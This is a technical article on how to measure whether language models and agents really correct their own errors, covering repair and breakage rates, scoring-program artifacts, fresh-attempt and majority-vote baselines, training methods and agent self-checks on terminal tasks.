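The totals do not show whether the fall was more than chance. GPT-4 would have the same net loss of eight answers if it broke eight and repaired none or if it broke 17 and repaired nine. McNemar's test gives a 0.8% probability of a result at least that uneven by chance in the first case and 17% in the second.

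Sometimes we can work out from the procedure how many answers were repaired and how many were broken. Huang and colleagues also ran a version that used the reference answers to decide which answers to revise, and the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. This version left correct answers alone, so it could not break any, and GPT-4 must have repaired exactly four of the nine wrong answers.

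### How the rates depend on the procedure and the tasks

Reitich's experiment with Llama 3.2 and Mistral shows how much the rates can change when two models swap roles. Given Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 40% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its correct ones to wrong ones. Given Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 80% of its wrong answers and lost 6% of its correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Each pair of rates describes one model answering one set of problems with help from one source.

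The swap changes both the answering model and the source of help, so we cannot tell how much each one matters. In another experiment, Reitich kept the answering model fixed. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs, all of which had passed their tests, and broke 28 (7.8%). When the prompt also included material written by Mistral, Llama broke 100 (28.0%). The extra material was the only difference, so it must account for the increase. The experiment included no faulty programs, so it does not measure whether the material would also help repair them.

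The wording of the revision instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral request to double-check. Instructions that pushed the models to switch answers added more breakages than repairs.

Even with a fixed model and prompt, the rates depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich measured how often Mistral changed its answers after reading Llama's solutions to arithmetic problems with one to five levels of nested operations. When the overall rates were used to predict Mistral's final accuracy on a new sample with the same mix of levels, the average error was 0.8 percentage points. When the new sample contained only problems from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced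 it to 3.8 points.

### Repairs and breakages in 2026

Zhang's September 2026 study of 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) is the broadest recent source of such counts. Each model answered the questions and then revised its answers without any new information. The study used BoolQ, the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. These are the six combinations for which Zhang gives full counts:

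| Model and task | Baseline | Errors repaired | Correct answers broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 of 463 (20.7%) | 40 of 2,807 (1.4%) | +1.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | −1.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | +25.5 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | +6.5 points |
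| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 301 of 750 (40.1%) | 50 of 1,496 (3.3%) | +11.2 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 213 of 805 (26.5%) | 49 of 1,441 (3.4%) | +7.3 points |

On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B repaired more errors than OLMo but also broke four times as many correct answers, so its accuracy fell. At its repair and breakage rates, revision raises accuracy only when the baseline is below 86.5%, and the model started at 89.3%.

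Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Distill-Qwen 14B each changed 44 correct answers to wrong ones on GSM8K, but Llama started with far fewer correct. If Llama kept repairing wrong answers and breaking correct ones at the same rates, revision would stop helping once its initial accuracy reached about 65%.

These counts need some caution because Zhang had item-by-item records for only two of the 82 combinations of model and task, neither of which is in the table. The other 80 rest on saved summaries, and the settings varied between models. In one of the two combinations with records, OLMo 3 7B had 533 correct GSM8K answers before and after revision, and no answer changed between correct and wrong. In the other, revision repaired 27 of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers and broke 31, reducing its correct answers from 1,220 to 1,216.

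Llama 3.1 8B's baseline of 17.4% is also very low for grade-school mathematics. If the first prompt gave the model too little room to work through the problems, part of the 25.5-point gain came from a second chance to solve them rather than from finding mistakes. Errors in how a program extracts the final answer can also be miscounted as repairs or breakages.

*SIRIS* (2026) gives counts for two recent commercial models, a type Zhang did not test. Its test measures whether models can tell when errors in a simulator make a recommendation invalid. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its choices, it corrected 31 and made 10 new errors, raising its judgement score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, so its score rose by only 1 point even though the review altered the outcome of 32 choices.

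### Differences between tasks

In Zhang's study, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. High baseline accuracy may explain some of the losses on BoolQ, but the rates at which revision repairs wrong answers and breaks correct ones also vary greatly between tasks.

Stav and colleagues tested five newer models on several kinds of problem. In SAT, a model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE is a set of expert-level exam questions. The table below gives rates calculated from the researchers' counts. The first figure in each cell is the correction rate, the share of wrong answers that revision repaired, and the second is the corruption rate, the share of correct answers that it broke.

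| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 1% | 22% / 7% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% / 1% | 24% / 25% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / 0.5% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

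The Gemini Pro row combines two versions, 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH and 2.5 Pro on HLE.

On SAT, Mistral Large repaired just under half of its errors and the other four models repaired more than half, while all five changed few or no correct answers to incorrect ones. A model that can check each part of the formula can confirm a correct answer and find what is wrong with an incorrect one. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues included tasks whose answers can be broken into separate parts among the cases favourable to self-correction.

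Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BBEH. They had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rate how easily answers to each of its tasks could be checked. Revision tended to produce larger gains on tasks rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). The ratings are language models' judgements, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The high corruption rates on HLE did little harm to accuracy. DeepSeek lost 63% of its correct answers, yet its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20%, because it had few correct answers to lose. With baselines this low on a multiple-choice test, many of the correct first answers may have been lucky guesses, which a model will usually lose if it guesses again.

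Revision lowered Claude's accuracy on the multiple-choice part of BBEH only from 35% to 34.5%, but it changed the correctness of about a quarter of the answers. Of all its answers, 12.75% went from wrong to correct and 13.25% went from correct to wrong.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared several correction methods on seven question sets, averaging over a range of models. The average gain was 12.7 points on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, 5.0 points on MATH's competition problems and 0.2 points on everyday-knowledge questions. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points. The method mattered as much as the task, with results on GSM8K ranging from a gain of 5.8 points to a loss of 18.8.

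Tie and colleagues conclude that correction helps most on complex reasoning, but they report only total scores. A small gain could therefore mean that few answers changed, or that many repairs were offset by nearly as many breakages. The baseline on GPQA was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among its usual four options. Something other than a lack of knowledge was probably lowering the first scores, and part of the large gain on GPQA may come from fixing that problem.

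### Do stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors?

The most accurate of the three models Li tested corrected the smallest share of its own errors, which Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox". On 500 grade-school problems, DeepSeek was 94% accurate and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 was 66% accurate and corrected 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku was 70% accurate and corrected 43 of 148 (29%). Li's explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are "deeper", because it no longer makes arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix, and fails mainly when it misunderstands the problem.

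The explanation is plausible, but the difference is weak evidence for it. The 95% interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. If all three models had the same underlying rate, a gap this large between DeepSeek and the other two combined would occur about one time in five.

The ranking also reversed under another prompt. Li asked each model to locate its error and then gave it that location as a hint. DeepSeek corrected 8 of its 30 errors (27%), compared with 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude. DeepSeek did better with these hints than without them, contrary to the abstract's claim that they hurt all the models. The numbers are again too small to show that the stronger model is better at using hints.

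Li's direct evidence for deeper errors is how each model labeled its own mistakes. By these labels, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were arithmetic slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But a model that misunderstood a problem may also misjudge why it failed. The labels also cannot cover all 30 of DeepSeek's errors, because Li reports 44% in one category and no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%.

Wrong reference answers could produce the same pattern. Suppose 10 of the 500 reference answers were wrong and all three models had solved those problems correctly. The evaluator would count those 10 correct answers as errors for each model, and no model could be expected to "correct" them. Excluding them would raise DeepSeek's correction rate from 17% to 25%, but GPT-3.5's only from 27% to 28%. Wrong reference answers affect an accurate model's rate far more because it has few errors.

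Results from other models conflict on whether more accurate models repair a larger share of their errors. In Zhang's counts for GSM8K, the model with 79.5% baseline accuracy repaired 48% of its errors, while the model with 17.4% repaired 35%. In the SAT results from Stav and colleagues, the correction rate broadly rises with baseline accuracy, from 50% for Mistral Large (35% baseline) to 100% for Gemini Pro (97% baseline), which had very few errors to repair. On the open-answer part of BBEH, however, Gemini Pro had by far the highest baseline (81%) and the lowest correction rate (9%), which fits Li's hypothesis.

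Stronger models therefore correct a smaller share of their errors on some tasks, but not consistently. They tend to gain less from revision, but that follows from the identity. Gemini Pro repaired every error on SAT and gained only 3 points.

To test whether a strong model's errors are harder to repair, an evaluator would have to compare two models on the same errors. The evaluator could give both models the same wrong solutions and count the repairs, or look only at problems that both models got wrong. Comparing each model on its own errors mixes the difficulty of the errors with the ability to fix them.

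### Revising more than once

If one round of revision helps, a developer may be tempted to run several. The simplest model of this process puts every output in one of two states, correct or wrong, and assumes that the same two rates apply in every round. If *aₜ* is accuracy after round *t*, then

*aₜ* = *aₜ₋₁* × (1 − *γ*) + (1 − *aₜ₋₁*) × *c*

In the running example, accuracy would rise from 80% to 84.0%, 86.7%, 88.5%, 89.8% and 90.6% over five rounds. The gains shrink because each round leaves fewer errors to repair and more correct outputs to break. Accuracy approaches the level at which repairs and breakages cancel:

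long-run accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *γ*) = 0.30 ÷ 0.325 = 92.3%

Repeated revision would move accuracy towards the break-even baseline of 92.3% from any starting point, so a system that began at 95% would get worse. At 92.3%, each round would still repair about 23 outputs in 1,000 and break another 23, so which outputs ended up wrong would depend on when the developer stopped.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula and tested it on eight sets of tasks with eight models, with GPT-4 Turbo among the most capable. They estimated the two rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. The later rounds are the real test, because the identity is exact and the first round therefore fits almost automatically. In another experiment,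 they set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100%, and its final accuracy was about the same each time.

If a perfect checker prevents the system from revising correct answers, *γ* is 0 and the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%. In the example, accuracy would be 96.6% after five rounds. This prediction assumes that the system can repair every error given enough attempts.

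Constant rates are a strong assumption because some errors are easier to repair than others. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of repairing each of 100 errors in each round and can never repair the other 100. In the first round, it repairs 60 of the 200 errors, the same 30% as before. Of the 140 original errors that remain, only 40 are repairable, and the second round fixes 24 of them, or 17% of the 140. At least 100 outputs will stay wrong, so accuracy can never exceed 90%, although the formula gives 92.3%.

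Li's results suggest that this can happen. If each model had kept correcting errors at its single-round rate and no repaired answer had broken again, three rounds would have corrected about 42% of DeepSeek's errors, 61% of GPT-3.5's and 64% of Claude's. When Li let the models check and solve again for up to three rounds, they corrected 20%, 68% and 61%. Constant rates describe the two weaker models fairly well, but DeepSeek made almost no progress after the first round. The comparison is rough because the repeated procedure used a separate verification step, but DeepSeek's shortfall supports the idea of deeper errors better than its single-round rate does.

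Yang and colleagues found that the rates stayed nearly constant, but they show this check only for Llama 3 8B. Their theory allows each question to have its own rates, but using one pair of rates for the whole set fails when the errors differ a great deal.

The model also assumes that only the current answer matters, not how the system arrived at it. Yang and colleagues met this condition by giving the system only its latest answer in each round. Many systems keep the whole conversation, and a system with a record of having already changed its answer twice may behave differently the third time.

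A chain of different steps raises the same difficulty. Reitich had Mistral answer a problem, answer again after reading Llama's solution, and pass the result to Qwen 2.5 for checking and repair. Combining the rates for each step into one prediction for all problems overestimated final accuracy on pairs of linear equations by 12.1 percentage points. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced that error to 1.7 points, but on the hardest arithmetic problems the overestimate fell only from 10.7 points to 6.2.

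A developer who plans several rounds of revision should count repairs and breakages in each round, using the outputs the previous round produced. If the correction rate falls from one round to the next, the earlier rounds have probably fixed the easy errors, and the remaining rounds may break more outputs than they repair.

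## Checking that a measured gain is real self-correction

Revision can appear to fix an output even if the system never found a mistake. The scoring program may have failed to read the first answer, the model may have been luckier on its second attempt, or the experiment may have given the model help it would not have in real use. Training can also raise the final score without making the model better at revising.

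### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

Many evaluations use a program to find the final answer in the model's text, and mark the output wrong if the program finds none. A revision can therefore look like a repair when it only puts the same answer in a form the program can find. It can also seem to break a correct answer when it runs out of tokens before stating the answer.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate these effects with an exact formula:

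change in accuracy = answer changes + answers that became readable − answers that became unreadable

The "answer changes" term is repairs minus breakages among outputs that had a readable answer both before and after revision. The next term covers outputs that had no readable answer at first but were correct after revision. The last term covers outputs that were correct at first but had no readable answer after revision. Each term is a share of all outputs.

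In the running example, revision repairs 60 outputs and breaks 20. Suppose the program could not read 50 of the 200 outputs it marked wrong, and revision made all 50 readable. Of those, 40 were correct. Suppose also that 5 of the 20 broken outputs were marked wrong only because revision made them unreadable.

| What happened | Outputs | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Readable both times, wrong to correct | 20 | +2.0 points |
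| Readable both times, correct to wrong | 15 | −1.5 points |
| Became readable, correct after revision | 40 | +4.0 points |
| Correct at first, became unreadable | 5 | −0.5 points |
| Total | | +4.0 points |

Accuracy still rises by 4 points, but answer changes account for only 0.5 of them. Among outputs that were readable both times, the correction rate is 20 out of 150, or 13%, compared with 30% before the split. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least as large as 20 corrections to 15 new errors about half the time.

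Some of the 40 newly readable answers may still be real repairs, because the split does not show what the model would have answered the first time. An evaluator can spot the problem by reporting the share of unreadable answers before and after revision, but needs a further test to learn what those answers were.

Chen, Qu and Wang applied the formula to 29 combinations of model, task and review prompt, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 12B. Revision raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B on MMLU by 14.5 points, of which 13.8 came from answers that became readable. Gemma gained 4 points on MMLU without changing any answer that was readable both before and after revision.

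Changing the prompts could turn an accuracy loss from revision into a gain. The first prompts marked where the answer should go with a placeholder, which the models sometimes copied. The review prompt also encouraged long solutions that ran out of tokens. With these prompts, revision lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5 2B on MMLU by 5.3 points. With clearer prompts and more tokens, revision raised accuracy by 8 points, even though answer changes contributed −2.3 points.

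When the prompts changed, the contribution of answer changes went from about +4.4 points to −4.7 for Qwen3.5 0.8B on ARC-Challenge, one of the eight combinations they compared. This contradicts their statement that the contribution stayed small and stable. However, the earlier multiple-choice scores were unreliable because the program sometimes took a stray letter from unfinished reasoning as the answer.

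### Forcing a readable answer

To test whether the unreadable outputs already contained an answer, Chen, Qu and Wang kept everything the models had written before and after revision. They added a short cue, such as "Final answer (a single letter):", and let the models continue only with a valid option, so every output had a readable answer. If readability explained the gains, the change in accuracy should have shrunk to the part due to changed answers.

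With the control, Qwen3.5 9B's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, and a 2-point gain by the 0.8B model became a 1.7-point loss. The control closed a median 71% of the gap between the total change and the part due to answer changes. The abstract reports this median for 14 combinations and the main text for eight, but it matches only the six in which at least 8% of first answers were unreadable. In those six, the control closed 55% to 85% of the gap.

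Chen, Qu and Wang acknowledge that the cue is a new question, so the model may work out an answer that its earlier text did not contain. They cannot explain why the 4B and 9B models kept gains of about 5 points on MMLU, but one possibility is that the unreadable answers include some real repairs. They did not preregister the study and decided which combinations to exclude after seeing early data. They also left out tasks whose answers take too many forms to restrict in this way.

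Revision really helped on one of those tasks, TriviaQA. Qwen3.5 4B gained 3.3 points on it, and 3.0 of those points came from answer changes.

The main experiment used no model larger than 12 billion parameters. Exploratory runs with two much larger models produced gains of 8 to 27.5 points, and answer changes contributed nothing on balance. But between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, so these runs are weak evidence of how well large models revise when they have enough room to finish.

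A simpler check is to add the words "Therefore, my final answer is" to an unfinished answer and let the model continue, without asking it to reconsider. For Qwen3.5 4B on GSM8K, this turned 63.5% of the unreadable answers into correct ones, compared with 19% for full revision. On MMLU, full revision did better (56% against 41%), so there it probably did more than make answers readable.

Scoring errors that affect both versions equally do not create a false gain. The program that scored MATH marked about 28% of the readable answers wrong even though algebra software judged them correct. Correcting these errors barely changed the contribution of answer changes.

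### Revision or just another attempt

A model may give different answers when it answers the same question twice, so some errors disappear without any checking. Suppose the system in the running example always gets 600 of the 1,000 questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 400. It gets about 800 right on any attempt. If it answers everything again without seeing its first answers, it will correct about 100 of its 200 errors and get about 100 of its 800 correct answers wrong. Its correction rate will be about 50%, while its accuracy stays at about 80%.

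Although this system cannot detect errors, it would also change wrong answers at least four times as often as correct ones, because all its wrong answers come from questions on which its answers vary.

The control is to have the model answer the same questions again without seeing its first answers. If the system revises only the outputs it vetoes, the model should retry only those questions. In the running example, revision repairs 60 of the 120 wrong outputs that the self-check vetoes. If fresh attempts also got 60 of those 120 right, the self-check would have helped by choosing what to redo, but the model would have gained nothing from seeing its earlier work.

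*Reflection or Re-Generation?* made this comparison in July 2026 with five older models. The researchers ran each version ten times. One task, MalAlgoQA, gives a mathematics question and a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and asks which of four explanations leads to that answer. In a separate test, the researchers told the model whether its first answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy, fresh answer | Accuracy, revised answer | Errors corrected when told they were wrong |
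|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8% | 74.2% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7% | 76.2% | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 79.2% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 41.3% |

For four of the models, revised answers were about as accurate as fresh ones, but Claude's were significantly worse. When the models predicted film ratings from reviews, revision increased the squared error of all five by 8% to 29%. Part of this increase came from a prompt that asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. The increase was smaller, but did not disappear, when the prompt asked for changes only where the model found a specific error.

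The one exception in favour of revision was Claude on TISER, a test of reasoning about the order of events. Claude's revised answers scored 1.8 points higher than its fresh ones (95% interval 0.9 to 2.8), although the paper's text says no model gained significantly. All ten runs used the same 250 questions, so the gain may not carry over to others.

The researchers conclude that revision without outside information is better described as generating a new answer than as correcting an old one. Equal accuracy does not establish this, because two procedures can reach the same accuracy by changing different answers. They also found that models revised wrong answers on MalAlgoQA 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones, which they treat as evidence of error detection. But a ratio of four can arise without detection, as in the example above. An evaluator would need to know how often fresh attempts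 change wrong answers and how often they change correct ones.

When told that an answer was wrong, only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 clearly did better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among the other three options. Mistral and Llama did much worse than that, so they must often have kept the rejected answer or moved to another wrong one. The models kept at least 97% of their correct answers, but they had been told that these were correct, so the high retention rate doesn't show whether they could have recognised them without being told.

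The study also tested two newer models. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after revision, and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%. The researchers report no fresh-answer comparison for either.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Revision uses extra computation, so it should outperform other methods that use the same amount. The usual comparison is majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times independently and the system returns the most common answer.

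*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* shows how much this baseline matters. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of grade-school maths problems in one attempt. A debate in which three copies of the model read and criticised each other's answers over two rounds raised this to 83.0%. The debate used nine responses, however, and a vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

Methods that generate the same number of responses may still use different amounts of compute, because revisions can be long. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, used 12,461 tokens per problem for self-correction on a set of hard arithmetic problems and 1,811 for a single agent. A fair comparison would be between self-correction and a vote among about seven single-agent answers, which would use a similar number of tokens.

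The evaluator has to save the answers themselves to calculate what a vote would have returned. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that recording only whether each answer was correct is not enough. If four of nine answers to a question are correct, the vote is wrong when the other five are identical but right when all five differ.

Voting can fail because none of the responses contains the correct answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. When a vote among 16 responses was wrong, the correct answer appeared among those responses only 43% of the time. A method that chooses among existing answers could not have fixed the other cases.

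They then collected eight more responses and replaced the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Further reasoning by the same model seldom changed the vote, and never did when at least seven responses had to agree. Running programs written by the model worked better. With six required to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones.

Ma and Zhang also took the eight responses from a different model. The weakest of the three models improved at some agreement levels when a stronger model supplied those responses. But a vote among the stronger model's eight responses alone, without the weaker model's 16, was more accurate than the combination at every level. An evaluator who gives a system help from another model should therefore also test that other model alone.

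### Help the system would not have in use

Some experiments use the reference answers to stop revising once an answer is correct, so their corruption rate is zero by design. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reports that stopping this way, with up to two revisions, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds.

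Guessing would have produced most of the first gain. Each question has five options, so a model told that its answer is wrong has four left. Two different guesses among those four would include the correct answer half the time. The model initially got 24.2% of answers wrong, and correcting half of them would raise accuracy to 87.9%.

The prompt can also reveal that an output is wrong. If an evaluator tests only wrong outputs and asks the model to correct its mistake, this hint is always accurate. The test then doesn't measure how the same prompt affects outputs that were already correct.

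When baseline accuracy is low, a model can improve its score by changing answers indiscriminately, even on a set that mixes correct and incorrect outputs. For example, a model that got 40% of yes-or-no questions right would score 60% if it reversed every answer. A high corruption rate (the share of correct answers changed to wrong ones) alongside the gain is a warning sign. The evaluator should include correct outputs in their normal proportion and repeat the test with a neutral prompt.

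A suggestive prompt can hide ability as well as exaggerate it. Llama 2 70B solved 62% of grade-school problems at first. After one revision, it solved 43.5% when asked to report any serious problems and 58% when asked to verify the answer and explain.

A weak first prompt leaves easy improvements for the revision to make. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own text, raised scores from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task of writing text that includes given concepts, but its feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. When *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

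Kamoi and colleagues found that many earlier studies of self-correction by prompting had used either weak first prompts or information from the reference answers. To avoid a weak first prompt, the evaluator should include every task instruction in it and improve it as carefully as the revision prompt. The first attempt also needs enough tokens to finish, or the evaluator will count completing a truncated answer as self-correction.

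### Models trained to correct themselves

Training can raise a model's final score by improving its first answers or by teaching it not to change them. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) reports the counts needed to separate these effects. Its method, SCoRe, first trains the model to give better second answers while keeping its first answers close to the original model's. It then trains the model to improve both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a correct one and a penalty for the reverse.

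The table gives their results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. The last two columns are shares of all the problems.

| Model | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned on example revisions | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SCoRe's final accuracy was 23 points higher than the original model's. Better first answers account for 7.4 of those points. Another 14.4 came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The share of correct first answers changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong first answers corrected rose from 9.7% to 14.5%.

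The fine-tuned model in the middle row learned from examples that included correct answers that stayed correct after revision. Its own revisions never changed whether an answer was right. But an evaluator who compared only the change from first to final accuracy would see an 11.2-point improvement over the original model, because the original model's revisions lowered its accuracy by that amount.

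SCoRe corrected 29 answers and broke 7, so its score did not come only from leaving answers unchanged. The evidence that it learned to repair errors is stronger for code. On HumanEval, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, its first answers were slightly less accurate than the original model's (52.4% against 53.7%), but the share of all problems in which revision fixed a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. On the mathematics problems, with 32 generations per problem, voting among 32 answers raised SCoRe's accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting among 16 answers, each revised once, raised it by 10.5.

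Without the special first stage, a model trained with reinforcement learning quickly learned to keep its answers. Kumar and colleagues also found that a model trained on a fixed set of errors got better at correcting those errors but worse at correcting its own. An evaluator therefore has to test the trained model on its own new answers.

Training a model only to check its own answers can also change its first answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded small Qwen2.5 models only for correctly judging whether their own mathematics answers were right. The models still solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. The 7B version averaged 38.4% on six test sets, compared with 38.9% for the version trained to solve problems, and used about a quarter of the tokens. These scores involved no separate revision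 step, so if such a model were then used for self-correction, part of any gain in final accuracy could come from better first answers.

The training also improved the models' verdicts. The smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%. This figure combines error recall and false vetoes, and it doesn't measure how well the model judges its own work. The training batches contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so a model might learn to veto too readily when most of its answers are correct.

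In another test, the models continued reasoning that contained planted errors, and those trained to verify recovered from those errors more often. Chen, Wang and colleagues report no matching test on correct reasoning, so the result does not show how often these models would abandon correct work.

To show that training improved self-correction, an evaluator needs the original and trained models' accuracy before and after revision, and their correction and corruption rates. If the training targeted the self-check, the evaluator also needs each model's error recall and false-veto rate on its own outputs. Because the two models make different errors, both should also revise the same saved answers.

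## Testing agents that check their work before finishing

An agent's output is often the state of a computer, such as edited files, an installed program or a server that answers requests. The agent mixes building and checking across many commands, so the record doesn't show where its first answer ends and its self-check begins. To learn whether the agent catches its own errors, an evaluator has to find when the agent first had a complete solution and test the computer's state at that point.

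In September 2026, Luo and colleagues tested ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each agent attempted every task three times, producing 2,669 usable records.

### Locating and replaying the first solution

Three language models served as judges and read each record without seeing the official score. They looked for the earliest attempt that covered the whole task and could have been submitted, even if it was wrong. A complete draft counted even if the agent later called it preliminary, but a plan or a half-written program did not. The judges had to name the exact command that completed the solution, because an agent can write a program and test it within one step.

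The judges then decided whether the agent had checked that solution. A check had to produce outside evidence, for example by running the program, compiling it or opening the file it had written. A remark that the work looked correct did not count. The judges gave one of three verdicts on the first round of checks, which ends when the agent begins a repair:

- "Error" means that at least one check produced clear evidence of a fault, even if other checks passed.
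- "No error" means that at least one check produced evidence in the solution's favour and none produced evidence against it.
- "Unresolved" means that the checks gave no usable result.

Luo and colleagues checked whether the solution was correct by starting a fresh copy of the task's environment, repeating the agent's commands up to the one the judges had named, and running the official test. Comparing the test result with the verdict gives error recall, the false-veto rate and the other measures of the self-check. The official score at the end of the run gives the repair rate.

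In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that addition gives the same result in either order. It wrote a proof with no gaps, which the judges marked as its first solution. That proof failed the official test on replay. The agent did not have the test result, but it compiled the proof and got an error message, so the verdict was "error". It then corrected the faulty step, and the final proof passed.

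### Results for ten agents

| Measure | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were correct | 31.93% | 12% to 49% |
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98% to 100% |
| Wrong solutions detected (error recall) | 61.43% | 49% to 72% |
| Correct solutions passed | 90.25% | 87% to 93% |
| Error verdicts that were right (veto precision) | 92.65% | 85% to 99% |
| Passed solutions that were correct (pass reliability) | 51.52% | 30% to 67% |
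| Detected errors repaired (repair rate) | 49.36% | 24% to 76% |
| Final solutions that were correct | 57.34% | 27% to 79% |

The agents almost never skipped checking, so telling them to check would have changed little. They failed mainly because their checks missed the error or because they could not fix it.

Veto precision is high largely because 68% of the first solutions were wrong, so an agent that vetoed every solution would have been right 68% of the time. Since 90.25% of correct solutions passed and under 1% of checks were unresolved, the false-veto rate was a little over 9%. In 1,000 first solutions, the checks would therefore veto about 418 of the 681 wrong ones and about 30 of the 319 correct ones, for a precision of 93%.

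If 90% of first solutions were correct, the same rates would produce about 61 justified error verdicts and 85 false ones. Veto precision would fall to about 42%, and pass reliability would rise above 95%.

Error recall may not stay the same as agents improve, however. The agents are listed here by how often their first solutions were correct:

| Agent | First solution correct | Error recall | Pass reliability | Repair rate | Final solution correct |
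|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 43.9% | 25.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8% | 62.8% | 44.7% | 36.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.3% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
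| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

Agents with better first solutions tended to detect a smaller share of their errors (a correlation of −0.87), possibly because a weak agent's errors often crash the program, while a strong agent's errors more often let it run but do the wrong thing. The stronger agents were much better at repairing the errors they did detect.

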